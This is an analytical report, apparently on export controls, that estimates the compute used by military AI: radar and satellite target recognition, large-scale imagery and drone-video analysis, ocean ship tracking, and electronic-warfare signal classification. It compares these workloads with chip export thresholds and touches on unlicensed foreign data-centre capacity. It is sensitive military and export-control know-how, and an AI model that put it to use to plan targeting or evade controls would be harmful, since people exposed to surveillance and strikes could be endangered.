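8 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.35 × 259,200 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP

This is nine times the estimate for SARATR-X-v2 but about 1/440,000 of a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP. Even repeating the SARATR-X-v2 run a hundred times with different settings would take about 1,800 H100-hours, or less than four weeks on three H100s.

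### The largest image models

Some models for satellite images are much bigger. Prithvi-EO-2.0, from NASA and IBM, has 600 million parameters in its largest version and took about 58,000 A100-hours to train. SkySense, a two-billion-parameter model from Ant Group and Wuhan University in China, was trained on 80 A100s. Even two months of continuous training on that cluster would total about 115,000 A100-hours. Meta's DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, has 6.7 billion parameters and took 61,440 H100-hours. Meta also trained a version on about 500 million satellite images.

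The figures below are estimates calculated from the inputs above, except for the GPU-hours of DINOv3 itself. The estimates assume 35% utilisation for A100s and 40% for H100s.

| Training run | FLOP | H100-hours | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 on Zhousidun | 5.5 × 10^16 | 0.04 | 1/1,800,000,000 |
| SARATR-X | 7 × 10^18 | 5 | 1/14,000,000 |
| SARATR-X-v2, smaller model | 2.5 × 10^19 | 18 | 1/4,000,000 |
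| XuanJian-DINOSAR, if 100 passes | 3.5 × 10^19 | 25 | 1/2,900,000 |
| Eight A100s for three days | 2.3 × 10^20 | 160 | 1/440,000 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, largest version | 2.3 × 10^22 | 16,000 | 1/4,400 |
| SkySense, if two months | 4.5 × 10^22 | 32,000 | 1/2,200 |
| DINOv3, largest version | 8.7 × 10^22 | 61,440 | 1/1,100 |

The DINOv3 run is more than a thousand times larger than any of the radar runs, but 26 H100s could still complete it in a hundred days. A foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies about 760 H100s without a licence, enough to finish the run in under four days.

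The extra scale helped very little in recognising vehicles in radar images. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025), Nathan Inkawhich of the US Air Force Research Laboratory compared 16 backbones on ten tests, without adjusting them to the task. Each test image received the label of the training image for which the backbone's output was most similar.

| Backbone | Parameters | Pretraining images | Average accuracy |
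|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 million | web photographs | 29.5% |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | web photographs | 30.7% |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | web photographs | 34.4% |
| DINOv3 | 304 million | web photographs | 30.8% |
| DINOv3 | 304 million | satellite photographs | 25.6% |
| SAR-SimCLR | 11 million | radar | 60.3% |
| DINOv2, further trained | 86 million | web, then 110,000 radar images | 61.6% |

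An 11-million-parameter model trained on radar images beat one 600 times its size by 26 percentage points. The version of DINOv3 trained on satellite images did worse than the same-size version trained on web photographs, even though satellite images might seem closer to the task. Inkawhich's explanation is that models trained on satellite images learn to describe whole scenes, while those trained on web photographs learn to describe objects.

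The comparison puts the large models at a disadvantage because it tests them without adjusting them. When Inkawhich added a small set of trainable parameters to the 86-million-parameter DINOv2 and fine-tuned them on labelled radar images, the model's average rose from 29.5% to 71.7%. With the same fine-tuning, the version with extra radar pretraining reached 73.5%. Radar pretraining therefore matters most to a developer who has few labels or cannot adjust the backbone. There is no equivalent result for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which might well do better.

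The benefit of scale is more visible once the training data are suitable. The larger SARATR-X-v2 model scored 68.7 on a general radar detection test, against 63.4 for the smaller one, probably with three to four times the compute. However, it did slightly worse on two ship and vehicle classification tests. RingMoE is much bigger, with 14.7 billion parameters in its full version, and was developed using 400 million satellite images. A compressed form of it scored 94.2 at finding ships, barely above the 94.0 for SARATR-X-v2.

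A better training method improved accuracy more than size did. Li and colleagues trained the network to predict outlines that speckle barely affects, instead of raw pixels. With one labelled example per vehicle type, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 93.4%, while compute increased by about 5%.

### Missing images

The Zhousidun detector shows how a small dataset limits performance. It scored an mAP of 0.926 on the dataset's own test images, which come from the same kinds of sources as the training images. Gupta and colleagues then built a computer model of an Arleigh Burke destroyer at sea and rendered it from many angles, as a small drone or a satellite might photograph it. On these images, the score fell to 0.45. On views from nearly overhead, the score was 0.34, and the detector found only 18% of the radars and launchers, though 92% of its detections were correct. The team thought it unlikely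 that any military would field such a model, but considered it a good starting point for a model trained with a small number of additional real images.

More passes through the same 557 images would not have helped, because the scores levelled off after about 150 of the 200 passes. The dataset lacks views from above and a wider range of ships. It includes dozens of American destroyers, which news outlets and the US Navy photograph often, but only one image each of Norwegian, Spanish and Australian vessels. Equipment that an adversary keeps hidden or has only just introduced will be even rarer in public images.

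Radar images are scarcer still, because taking them requires a radar satellite or aircraft, and labelling them requires trained analysts. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), an NUDT paper that introduces a larger replacement for MSTAR, an American dataset from the 1990s, reports that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on the older dataset. MSTAR covers ten types of vehicle, mostly military, on simple grassy ground. The new dataset covers 40 types, but they are civilian cars, buses, trucks and tractors. Researchers can use it to study recognition methods, but a military that wants to recognise a particular air-defence system still has to find images of that system.

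A detector that recognises a vehicle well in some images can also fail on it when conditions change. Using the NUDT dataset, Inkawhich fine-tuned backbones on images from one set of conditions and tested them on images from another. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three versions of the 86-million-parameter DINOv2 that differ in their pretraining.

| Difference between training and test images | Web photographs only | Also 110,000 other radar images | Also 68,000 unlabelled images from the NUDT dataset |
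|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| Radar frequency band | 95.2 | 94.0 | 97.6 |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 87.7 | 84.5 | 95.5 |
| Angle at which the radar looks down | 45.6 | 44.1 | 63.8 |
| Compass direction of the view | 34.8 | 36.6 | 66.0 |
| Simple or cluttered background | 23.0 | 27.1 | 47.6 |

All three versions were nearly perfect under familiar conditions but poor against an unfamiliar background. The 110,000 radar images from other datasets hardly improved the fine-tuned model's performance under changed conditions. Unlabelled images from the NUDT dataset helped a lot, because they showed the same kinds of vehicle, imaged by the same radar in more varied surroundings. An army therefore needs images of its targets where they will be, such as among trees or beside buildings, not only on a test range.

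Weather affects photographs more than radar. Cloud is the most common obstruction in satellite photographs, and training cannot help a model detect a ship hidden beneath it. Radar works through cloud, but a military needs enough radar satellites or aircraft to rely on it. The effect of camouflage is harder to assess because the public tests concentrate on vehicles in the open. Nets, decoys and added metal would change a vehicle's radar image, and there is no obvious reason to expect a detector to handle them better than a new background unless its developers have collected examples.

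### Replacing images with compute

Developers can try to make up for missing images by simulating them. Inkawhich tested this approach with SAMPLE, in which all the training images are simulations of ten types of ground vehicle and all the test images are real. The DINOv2 model with radar pretraining reached 72.4% after full fine-tuning, compared with 99.4% on a similar test with real training images. The original SARATR-X reached 89%, but its pretraining collection included real images of the same types of vehicle. Simulation can therefore replace part of the missing data, and it works better when some real images are available too.

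Training on simulated images requires modest extra compute. Training a large YOLOv8 detector on a million of them for 100 passes would take an estimated 5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 35 H100-hours. Producing the images adds to this, and accurate radar simulation can be slow. The simulation also requires detailed three-dimensional models of the equipment and its materials. For a new enemy vehicle, an intelligence service may find these models as hard to get as photographs.

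Longer training is not a substitute either, because a model can overfit, memorising its training images at the expense of performance on new ones. An earlier NUDT model began to overfit at 400 passes through about 95,000 radar images, and SARATR-X reports the same tendency in longer runs. Adjusting more of the model can have a similar effect. When Inkawhich fine-tuned all 87 million parameters of the best backbone instead of adding 1.35 million new ones, average accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.1%.

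Adding more images, by contrast, improved accuracy substantially and took little compute. The 68,000 unlabelled NUDT images raised average accuracy without fine-tuning from 61.6% to 79.6%, using an estimated 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or three H100-hours. That average overstates the benefit because seven of the ten tests use the same dataset as the added images. But accuracy also rose from 59.5% to 72.9% on SAMPLE, which supplied none of them. Inkawhich concluded that data is highly valuable even when unlabelled.

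Unlabelled data are also the best reason to think target recognition could one day need much more compute. All the radar models here were trained on public collections of fewer than 400,000 images, while a military with its own satellites may have hundreds of millions. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of images and the number of parameters. If the PLA trained a model the size of DINOv3 on such an archive and passed each image through the network about ten times, the final run would again take something like 60,000 H100-hours. Meta estimated that its whole DINOv3 project took about nine million H100-hours, equal to 3,750 H100s running for a hundred days, but it has published the method and the trained model for others to adapt.

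## Analysing satellite images and drone video at scale

A detector that took a few H100-hours to train may then have to examine every image that a country's satellites and drones collect. The compute this takes depends on the number of pixels, which rises with the area covered, the image resolution and how often the sensors return to the same place. Militaries collect far more imagery than people can look at, but an ordinary detector can analyse it without an enormous amount of hardware. Running a large general-purpose model on every image, however, can take thousands of chips.

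### What the sensors collect

Commercial satellites provide the best public figures. Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, has ten imaging satellites that can photograph more than 3.5 million square kilometres a day at a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel. Vantor (2025) expected the total, including coarser images, to exceed 6 million square kilometres a day once its newest satellites were working.

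The nearest Chinese equivalent is Jilin-1, run by the company Chang Guang Satellite. An industry directory, Space Bandits' *Chang Guang Satellite*, counts 161 satellites launched by mid-2026. Sources disagree about how often they can photograph the same place. Chinese state media say about 40 times a day (CCTV+, *China-Commercial Space Sector/Development*, 2026). The reseller Apollo Mapping offers up to six times a day, and another reseller, Geopera, says once every one to three days in practice for images from a wide-area satellite. The state figure probably counts every chance any satellite has to photograph the place, while the resellers describe what a foreign customer can order. The PLA presumably gets better service than foreign customers do.

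A satellite that could photograph any of a thousand places on one pass may have time for only a few, so a revisit figure does not give the area covered. Geopera lists a strip width of 150 kilometres for the wide-area satellite, at 50 centimetres per pixel. The satellite moves over the ground at about 7 kilometres a second, so ten minutes of imaging would cover an estimated 630,000 square kilometres. A hundred such satellites, each imaging for ten minutes a day, would cover 63 million square kilometres daily. Assuming a hundred is generous, since most of the Jilin-1 fleet photographs much narrower strips.

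Public counts of drone video are scarcer. In the mid-2010s the US Air Force kept roughly 60 Predator and Reaper patrols in the air at once, so a thousand simultaneous streams is high for large drones, but it may be low for a war with many small ones. Some aircraft carry wide-area cameras that film a whole town. One such camera, ARGUS-IS, which the US defence research agency DARPA developed around 2010, has 1.8 billion pixels and takes about 12 frames a second.

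### Three worked estimates

A whole satellite image is too large for a detector to process at once, so software cuts it into square tiles. The daily compute is:

FLOP per day = area ÷ pixel area ÷ pixels per tile × FLOP per tile × revisits

Revisits here means the number of times a day the sensors photograph the whole area. It equals one for a company's total daily coverage, which already includes repeat images.

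Suppose a detector searches 4 million square kilometres a day at 30 centimetres, slightly more than Vantor's capacity. The largest YOLOv8 detector takes about 258 billion FLOP for an image of 640 by 640 pixels, which scales to 6.6 × 10^11 FLOP for a tile of 1,024 by 1,024:

(4 × 10^12 m²) ÷ 0.09 m² ÷ (1.05 × 10^6) ≈ 42 million tiles

42 million × (6.6 × 10^11) ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP

One H100 at 40% utilisation would process the day's images in about 20 hours. At 10% utilisation, processing them within a day would take just over three H100s. Overlapping the tiles by a fifth in each direction, so that no ship is cut in half at an edge, would add a little over 50% to the compute. The hundred hypothetical Jilin-1 satellites would need about five H100s at 40% utilisation.

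Eight or nine chips just below the export floor of 1,600 TPP could replace the single H100. They would not need fast links between them, because each tile can go to a different chip. In frontier model training, by contrast, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results.

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text together and answers in words, needs far more. An analyst could ask it for anything unusual near a port, without first training a detector for that purpose. Some of these models turn each square of 28 by 28 pixels into one token, or about 1,300 tokens per tile. With 30 billion active parameters, the cost of reading one tile is:

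2 × (3 × 10^10) × 1,300 ≈ 7.8 × 10^13 FLOP

Processing the same 42 million tiles would then take 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP a day, or about a hundred H100s at 40% utilisation. Generating a 100-token answer for every tile would take an estimated 30 more H100s, at the 10% utilisation typical of text generation.

A hundred H100s could be too few, because military targets are small. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told The Cipher Brief that an object of interest fills about 0.02 percent of the field of view. In a single tile, that would be a patch of roughly 14 by 14 pixels, which is the size of a car at 30 centimetres per pixel and would fit inside one token. Enlarging each tile to twice its width and height would help the model detect the car, but would quadruple the requirement to about 400 H100s.

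For video, a thousand streams at 30 frames a second, each shrunk to 640 by 640 pixels for the same large detector, need:

1,000 × 30 × (2.58 × 10^11) ≈ 7.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s

That is about 20 H100s at 40% utilisation. Shrinking the frames loses small objects, but processing them in full high definition would take about 100 H100s. Analysing five frames a second instead of 30 would reduce this to 17, and a tracker can usually fill in the movement between frames. A single ARGUS-IS camera would need about 34 H100s if the detector searched every tile of every frame.

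### When demand reaches thousands of chips

The compute required grows in proportion to the area covered, how often it is imaged, and the FLOP used per tile. It also grows with the square of linear resolution, so if each pixel covers a strip of ground a third as wide, the same area takes nine times the compute. The estimates below give the number of H100s needed, running all day at 40% utilisation. The vision-language model in these estimates has 30 billion active parameters and processes every tile.

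| Coverage | Large detector | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million km² once a day at 30 cm | 0.8 | 97 |
| The same area at 10 cm | 7 | 870 |
| All the world's land once a day at 30 cm | 30 | 3,600 |
| 4 million km² every 15 minutes at 30 cm | 79 | 9,300 |
| All the world's land 40 times a day at 50 cm | 440 | 52,000 |

The last row assumes that the revisit figure from Chinese state media applies to every place at once, and no known constellation comes near that. The 15-minute interval is more plausible, since Vantor (2026) plans to photograph the same location that often with an enlarged fleet, though only for selected places and not for 4 million square kilometres.

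A detector would need fewer than a thousand H100s even for the workload in the last row. Vision-language models exceed that number at much smaller workloads. One with 450 billion active parameters, like the hypothetical frontier model described earlier, would need about 1,450 H100s for the first row alone. For a thousand high-definition video streams, the 30-billion-parameter model would need about 400 H100s to process one frame per second from each stream and 12,000 to process all 30.

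A military can avoid most of this by running the models in sequence. If the detector searches everything and passes 1% of the tiles to the 30-billion-parameter model, the workload in the first row needs about two H100s in total, and the 15-minute case about 170. The drawback is that the large model never processes what the detector misses, such as a new weapon that nobody has labelled. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), Whitworth described plans to find such anomalies, including a truck in an unexpected place and a weapons facility that has suddenly become busy.

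But finding changes does not necessarily require a large language model. Software can compare a new image with an old one of the same place and flag the differences without identifying what they are. A large image backbone takes about 4 trillion FLOP per tile, as estimated earlier, so processing all 42 million tiles for comparison would need five H100s. *NGA Seeks AI-Driven Solutions for Automated Global Change Detection* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the NGA asked companies in July for ways to detect changes automatically worldwide.

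### Maven and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

The best-known real system is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. According to Breaking Defense's *'Success begets challenges'* (2024), Bob Work, who launched the project as deputy defence secretary, recalled that seven-person teams working all week could process 15% of the video and the rest "just was thrown out".

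The NGA took over the imagery side in 2023. Its computer-vision models search incoming images and video for objects and give each one a location and a label. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that these detections appear inside yellow boxes in Maven Smart System, a separate program that combines them with other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Analysts check the labels.

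In August 2024 Whitworth said that Maven was slowing down because the agency was running many more models and detections on the same level of compute as in 2017. With chips from that period, the 4-million-square-kilometre search above would occupy about 170 of the P100s described earlier, at 20% utilisation, instead of one H100.

The agency then bought more computing power. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said the NGA was the largest user of H100s in Amazon's classified cloud regions and that its models were producing millions of detections a day. The delay in running the models had fallen by 80% in a year. Whitworth credited both better models and the purchase of enough computing power, but told Defense One that demand could soon exceed supply again.

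This is the best evidence against the one-chip estimate. Whitworth was also arguing for resources, but the slowdown was apparently real, and the largest user of H100s in a secure cloud would need more than one chip. The estimate leaves out images from government satellites, the many models the NGA runs on the same image, and the spare capacity it needs for a crisis.

An estimate for a heavy user might assume five times Vantor's imagery, 20 large detectors on every tile, the tile overlap mentioned above, and peaks of five times the average load:

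0.82 × 5 × 20 × 1.56 × 5 ≈ 640 H100s

The inputs to this estimate are guesses, and the real NGA figure is secret. In April, the NGA's new director told Congress that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*). All else equal, the estimate of 640 would grow to about 1,900. In practice, the number could be much lower if the 20 separate detectors shared one backbone, because most of the computation would run only once.

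Searching the archive could take more compute than analysing new images. Whitworth said that the NGA stored more than 290 petabytes (290 million gigabytes) in Amazon's cloud. If all of that were imagery at one byte per pixel, a large detector could search it in a hundred days on 54 H100s. The 30-billion-parameter vision-language model would need 6,300 H100s to do so in the same time, and would use 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-4. A military without that many chips could still search the most important parts of the archive.

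Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that compute thresholds exempt existing military surveillance and targeting systems. They were criticising a US reporting rule for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, not limits on chip exports. The deployment figures suggest that export limits could also exempt detectors, since a heavy user's 640 H100s would fit under the 760-chip ceiling for unlicensed foreign data centres. However, the PLA would want the chips in China because it could hardly send secret imagery abroad.

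### Bandwidth, delay and people

Getting the images to the ground is often harder than analysing them. At about 3 bits per pixel after compression, images of 4 million square kilometres at 30-centimetre resolution come to an estimated 17 terabytes a day. Sending that over a radio link of 1.2 gigabits a second, about the speed of a large imaging satellite's, would take 31 hours. Ten satellites could split the transmission into three hours each, but a ground station can see a low-flying satellite for only about ten minutes at a time, so each satellite would need more than one contact on every orbit.

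Laser links are faster. Space Bandits reports that Chang Guang has demonstrated one at 10 gigabits a second, which would cut the 31 hours to under four. But clouds block lasers, so the operator needs stations in several places with different weather.

Wide-area video produces even more data. ARGUS-IS generates about 170 gigabits a second before compression, about 600 times what a standard US military aircraft link can carry, so the aircraft sends only dozens of small windows that operators select. Ordinary drone video is easier to send but still takes a lot of storage. A thousand streams at 5 megabits a second would fill 54 terabytes a day, three times the satellite total.

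The number of chips also depends on how quickly the analysis must finish, because images arrive in bursts. If a satellite delivers 100,000 square kilometres at 30 centimetres in one batch, a single H100 takes half an hour to run the large detector over it. Finishing in a minute takes 30 H100s, or 3,500 with the vision-language model on every tile. Vantor's images reach the ground 15 minutes after the photograph at the fastest, so cutting the analysis from one minute to a few seconds has limited benefit. Defense Daily's *NGA’s Latency For Imagery Improves But More Data Requires More Compute* reports Whitworth's warning that growing satellite constellations could erode the agency's gains in speed.

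People are much slower than any of these machines. Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Automatic detection removes most of this work but adds the work of checking what it finds. Checking two million detections a day for ten seconds each would occupy about 700 people on eight-hour shifts. A detector that raised one false alarm in every thousand tiles would produce 42,000 a day from Vantor's images alone.

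Analysts must also label images to train the models. Whitworth told the 2024 conference that the workforce would object to spending 15% of the day on this. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a paper by the NGA's former director for analysis, blames slow American adoption mainly on institutions. Secrecy rules keep images from the developers who need them, approval procedures block necessary model updates, and analysts are personally accountable for judgements that software now helps to make. An intelligence report may only need to identify an object as a tank, but an officer choosing a target may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Labels that specific go out of date as an enemy modifies its equipment.

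Pierson believes that China has spread computer vision more widely through its forces, even where individual systems are less sophisticated. Pierson bases this judgement on open sources and is writing to persuade Washington to move faster. If the judgement is right, the PLA has made progress on problems that more chips would not have solved for the United States.

### Processing aboard satellites

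A satellite that analyses its own images can send the results to the ground instead of the full images. A million detections, each with a compressed picture of 100 by 100 pixels, would take about 4 gigabytes, compared with 17 terabytes for the full images. Pierson wants the United States to treat onboard analysis as a strategic requirement, partly because it would let satellites keep working when an enemy disrupts their communications.

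China has started building satellites for this purpose. The company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. They announced speeds of up to 744 trillion operations a second for each satellite and 5 quadrillion for the group, with a goal of 1,000 quadrillion for the full constellation. If these are 8-bit operations, the first 12 satellites match the peak speed of two or three H100s. The full constellation would match about 500, which is a lot of computing power for space but little compared with a frontier developer's fleet.

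One of these satellites, at 20% utilisation, could run the large detector on about 225 tiles a second. The wide-area Jilin-1 satellite photographs roughly 4,000 tiles a second, so ten minutes of imaging would take three hours to process. A satellite designer would therefore choose a smaller detector. The smallest YOLO11 needs about a fortieth of the compute per tile, so it could keep up, though it would miss more objects.

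Power and heat limit the computing hardware on a satellite, as they do on a drone. CCTV+ reports that the lightest new Jilin-1 satellites weigh about 20 kilograms, which is far too small to power an H100. Operators also have to upload new models as targets change, and analysts may want to see the full image before they trust an alarming detection.

### Tracking ships across an ocean

Tracking every ship across an ocean with several kinds of sensor is probably the most demanding imagery task that the PLA wants to perform. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Several asked for software to combine data from different sensors and track surface ships. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished systems.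 Pierson describes automated tracking already in use in the South China Sea, based on satellite images, coastal sensors and the identification signals that ships broadcast, although warships can switch those signals off.

Take 20 million square kilometres of the western Pacific, photographed every ten minutes at 3 metres per pixel. A 150-metre destroyer would be 50 pixels long, enough to find it but perhaps not to identify it. The large detector would need:

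(2 × 10^13 m²) ÷ 9 m² ÷ (1.05 × 10^6) × (6.6 × 10^11) × 144 ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP a day

That is about six H100s at 40% utilisation, or 18 for separate optical, infrared and radar coverage. Covering all three would take about 160 H100s at 1 metre per pixel and about 1,800 at 30 centimetres per pixel.

Combining detections into tracks adds little compute. For 10,000 ships, comparing every existing track with every new detection would take 100 million comparisons per sweep. At a thousand FLOP each, that is 10^11 FLOP, less than the detector uses on one tile. Keeping a thousand alternative histories, in case two ships cross paths or one disappears under cloud, would still take an H100 less than a second per sweep. The difficult parts are aligning sensors that measure position with different errors, and recognising the same ship in a photograph, a radar image and a radio signal.

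The main constraint is the number of satellites. Covering the area every ten minutes requires imaging 33,000 square kilometres a second, which takes 32 satellites over the region at every moment, each imaging a strip 150 kilometres wide. Because satellites in low orbits spend most of their time elsewhere, an evenly spread constellation would need about 800 of them for each type of sensor. Higher orbits avoid these gaps in coverage but provide less detail. China's Gaofen-4, which stays above one side of the Earth, produces images in which each pixel covers a patch of ground about 50 metres wide.

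A navy with fewer satellites can follow only the ships it cares about. If it photographs each ship every ten minutes, a warship at 30 knots travels about 9 kilometres between images, so the next image has to cover a circle of roughly 270 square kilometres. Following a hundred warships at 30-centimetre resolution means photographing 3.9 million square kilometres a day, and analysing those images takes one H100. But if cloud or a missed pass hides a ship for three hours, the circle grows to 87,000 square kilometres, and the navy needs radar, radio intercepts or a patrol aircraft to find the ship again.

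## Electronic warfare and signals analysis

A navy that loses sight of a ship under cloud can still find it if the ship uses its radar or radio. Listening for such transmissions is one part of electronic warfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Ground Electronic Warfare* describes the field as using the airwaves to detect, listen to, jam and deceive enemy radars and radio links, and to stop an enemy from doing the same.

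The US military divides electronic warfare into support, attack and protection. Electronic support finds and catalogues transmissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022). Electronic attack drowns out an enemy receiver with noise or feeds it false echoes. Electronic protection keeps friendly equipment working under attack. The methods listed in IEEE's *Electronic Warfare* include spreading a signal over many frequencies, making an antenna less sensitive in the direction of a jammer, and transmitting less often.

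A conventional system compares each signal with a library of known radars and radios. Each entry lists a signal's features and a prepared countermeasure. If an enemy radar switches to a new waveform, the library has no match, and engineers must study recordings before they can add an entry. A cognitive system is meant to handle the new signal without an entry by detecting that it is unfamiliar, inferring what the radar is doing, choosing a response and adjusting it according to how the radar reacts.

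### From signal to countermeasure

The receiver first turns the incoming wave into pairs of numbers, called I/Q samples, which record its strength and phase. Software then works through the steps below. Actual time limits are secret and depend on the radar, so the limits given here are estimates for one simple case, in which the receiver takes 100 million samples a second. The radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, each lasting 10 microseconds, and its beam is 2 degrees wide and turns once every ten seconds.

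| Step | What the system does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Measures the wave | 10 nanoseconds per sample |
| Detection | Separates a pulse from background noise | 10 microseconds, the length of the pulse |
| Classification | Works out the type of waveform | under 1 millisecond, before the next pulse |
| Identifying the emitter | Matches the signal to a model of radar, or to one transmitter with its own small hardware flaws | 56 milliseconds, while the beam points at the receiver |
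| Selecting a countermeasure | Chooses what to transmit, when and on which frequency | the rest of the same millisecond if the radar changes at every pulse; seconds if it keeps to a pattern |

Transmitting a false radar echo requires an even faster response, because each microsecond of delay makes the false target appear 150 metres farther from the radar. A dedicated circuit therefore copies and replays the pulse, and AI can only choose the circuit's settings in advance.

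### Why the models stay small

A data centre cannot process the signals within these limits. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back, by which time the radar has sent ten more pulses. The raw samples, at 16 bits per number, come to 3.2 gigabits a second, over ten times what a standard US military aircraft link can carry. The enemy may also jam that link.

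Even a data-centre chip inside the aircraft would run a large model too slowly. In *RF-GPT*, Zou, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about radio signals. On an Nvidia H200, the smaller model took 293 milliseconds to turn raw samples into a short answer, and the larger took 405. They recommend such models for monitoring the airwaves and for dialogue with operators, not for control loops faster than a millisecond.

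Specialised models need far less compute. *Radio-FM* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents five models with 2.4 million to 115 million parameters. Its compute figures appear to count each multiply–accumulate as one operation instead of two, so doubling them gives about 1 billion to 53 billion FLOP for a window of 1,024 samples. To process each window in a millisecond, a processor must sustain about 1 trillion FLOP/s for the smallest model and 53 trillion FLOP/s for the largest.

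Designers often use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA can process samples as they leave the receiver, with a short and predictable delay. AMD's VC1902, which combines programmable circuits with AI processors, peaks at about 133 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore about 1,060, below the AI chip rules' lowest threshold of 1,600. However, older US controls cover many programmable chips of this class.

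Only a very small network can process everything the receiver picks up. A receiver that takes 100 million samples a second produces about 98,000 windows a second. A simple classifier that uses 100 million FLOP per window would need about 10 trillion FLOP/s, which a chip like the VC1902 could plausibly sustain. The smallest Radio-FM model would need 96 trillion FLOP/s, over 70% of the chip's peak, a share few real workloads reach. A Fourier transform, which measures the energy at each frequency, needs only about 50,000 FLOP per window, or 5 billion FLOP/s. To run a larger network, the system can use the transform to find the signals and send only those to the network.

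### Training radio models

Much of the research on radio classifiers uses RadioML, a series of public datasets that Timothy O'Shea and colleagues started in 2016. The 2018 version has 2.56 million recordings of 24 types of modulation, the ways in which a transmitter codes information onto a wave. If a small classifier uses 10^8 FLOP per recording and makes 100 passes, its training takes an estimated:

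3 × 10^8 × (2.56 × 10^6) × 100 ≈ 7.7 × 10^16 FLOP

Old hardware is enough for signal detection and jamming classification. *Spectrum Sensing Based on Deep Learning Classification for Cognitive Radios* (2019) describes a signal detector trained on a V100, and the jamming classifier in *Few-Shot Recognition and Classification Framework for Jamming Signal* (2023) needed only a 1080 Ti gaming card.

Later datasets are larger and more varied. *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* (Boegner, Gulati and colleagues, 2022) introduced TorchSig, a free toolkit for generating artificial signals, and Sig53, a dataset made with it that contains 5 million examples of 53 signal types. Its wideband counterpart, from *Large Scale Radio Frequency Wideband Signal Detection & Recognition* (2022), has 550,000 recordings containing about 2 million signals, so a model must find each signal before identifying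 it.

Radio foundation models learn from many datasets at once, usually by filling in hidden parts of a recording, and developers then adapt them to particular tasks. Radio-FM used 20 million recordings from 15 datasets, equivalent to 11.6 million windows of 1,024 samples, and ten passes. For the largest version this gives at most:

3 × (5.25 × 10^10) × (1.16 × 10^7) × 10 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The true figure is probably less than half of that, because the main network skips the hidden 60% of each recording. One of the Radio-FM researchers works at the AI institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company.

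Other Chinese teams have attached signal encoders to open-weight language models. *MERLIN* (Shen, She and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one server with eight A100s, and its team included researchers from CETC and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The same university contributed to *PReD* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), whose 8.6-billion-parameter model converts signals into pictures and can suggest ways to resist jamming. *LEMMO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Zhejiang University, used up to four H100s for a 4-billion-parameter model that can take in eight million samples at a time.

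All the FLOP figures below are estimates. The estimate for Sig53 assumes 2 billion FLOP per recording and 50 passes through the data. For the wideband data, it assumes the large YOLOv8 detector and 100 passes. The MERLIN and RF-GPT figures assume 500 tokens per example. The PReD figure is an upper bound that assumes every example fills the maximum length. The LEMMO figure assumes a month of continuous training.

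| Model | Training data | Reported hardware | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small RadioML classifier | 2.56 million recordings | – | 7.7 × 10^16 | 0.05 |
| Sig53 classifier | 5 million recordings | – | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1 |
| Wideband detector | 550,000 recordings | – | 2.7 × 10^19 | 19 |
| Radio-FM, largest | 20 million recordings | – | 1.8 × 10^19 | 13 |
| MERLIN | 134,000 question–answer pairs | 8 A100s | 2.6 × 10^19 | 18 |
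| RF-GPT, 7 billion parameters | 625,000 question–answer pairs | 8 H200s | 3.9 × 10^19 | 28 |
| PReD | 1.33 million question–answer pairs, plus general images | 16 A100s | 1.3 × 10^21 | 900 |
| LEMMO | over 100,000 question–answer pairs | 4 H100s | 4.1 × 10^21 | 2,900 |

Even the LEMMO figure is about 1/24,000 of a frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP. Training the underlying language models took much more compute. PReD starts from Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens, using an estimated 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. But anyone can download that model, so a radio laboratory does not have to train it.

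Making a radio model larger does not always help. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Radio-FM on all the available labels, the 17-million-parameter version averaged 77.5% over 15 tests and the 115-million-parameter version averaged 77.8%. A small YOLOv8 detector beat the 7-billion-parameter RF-GPT at identifying broad families of modulation, 89% to 82%, though the detector did much worse at identifying exact types.

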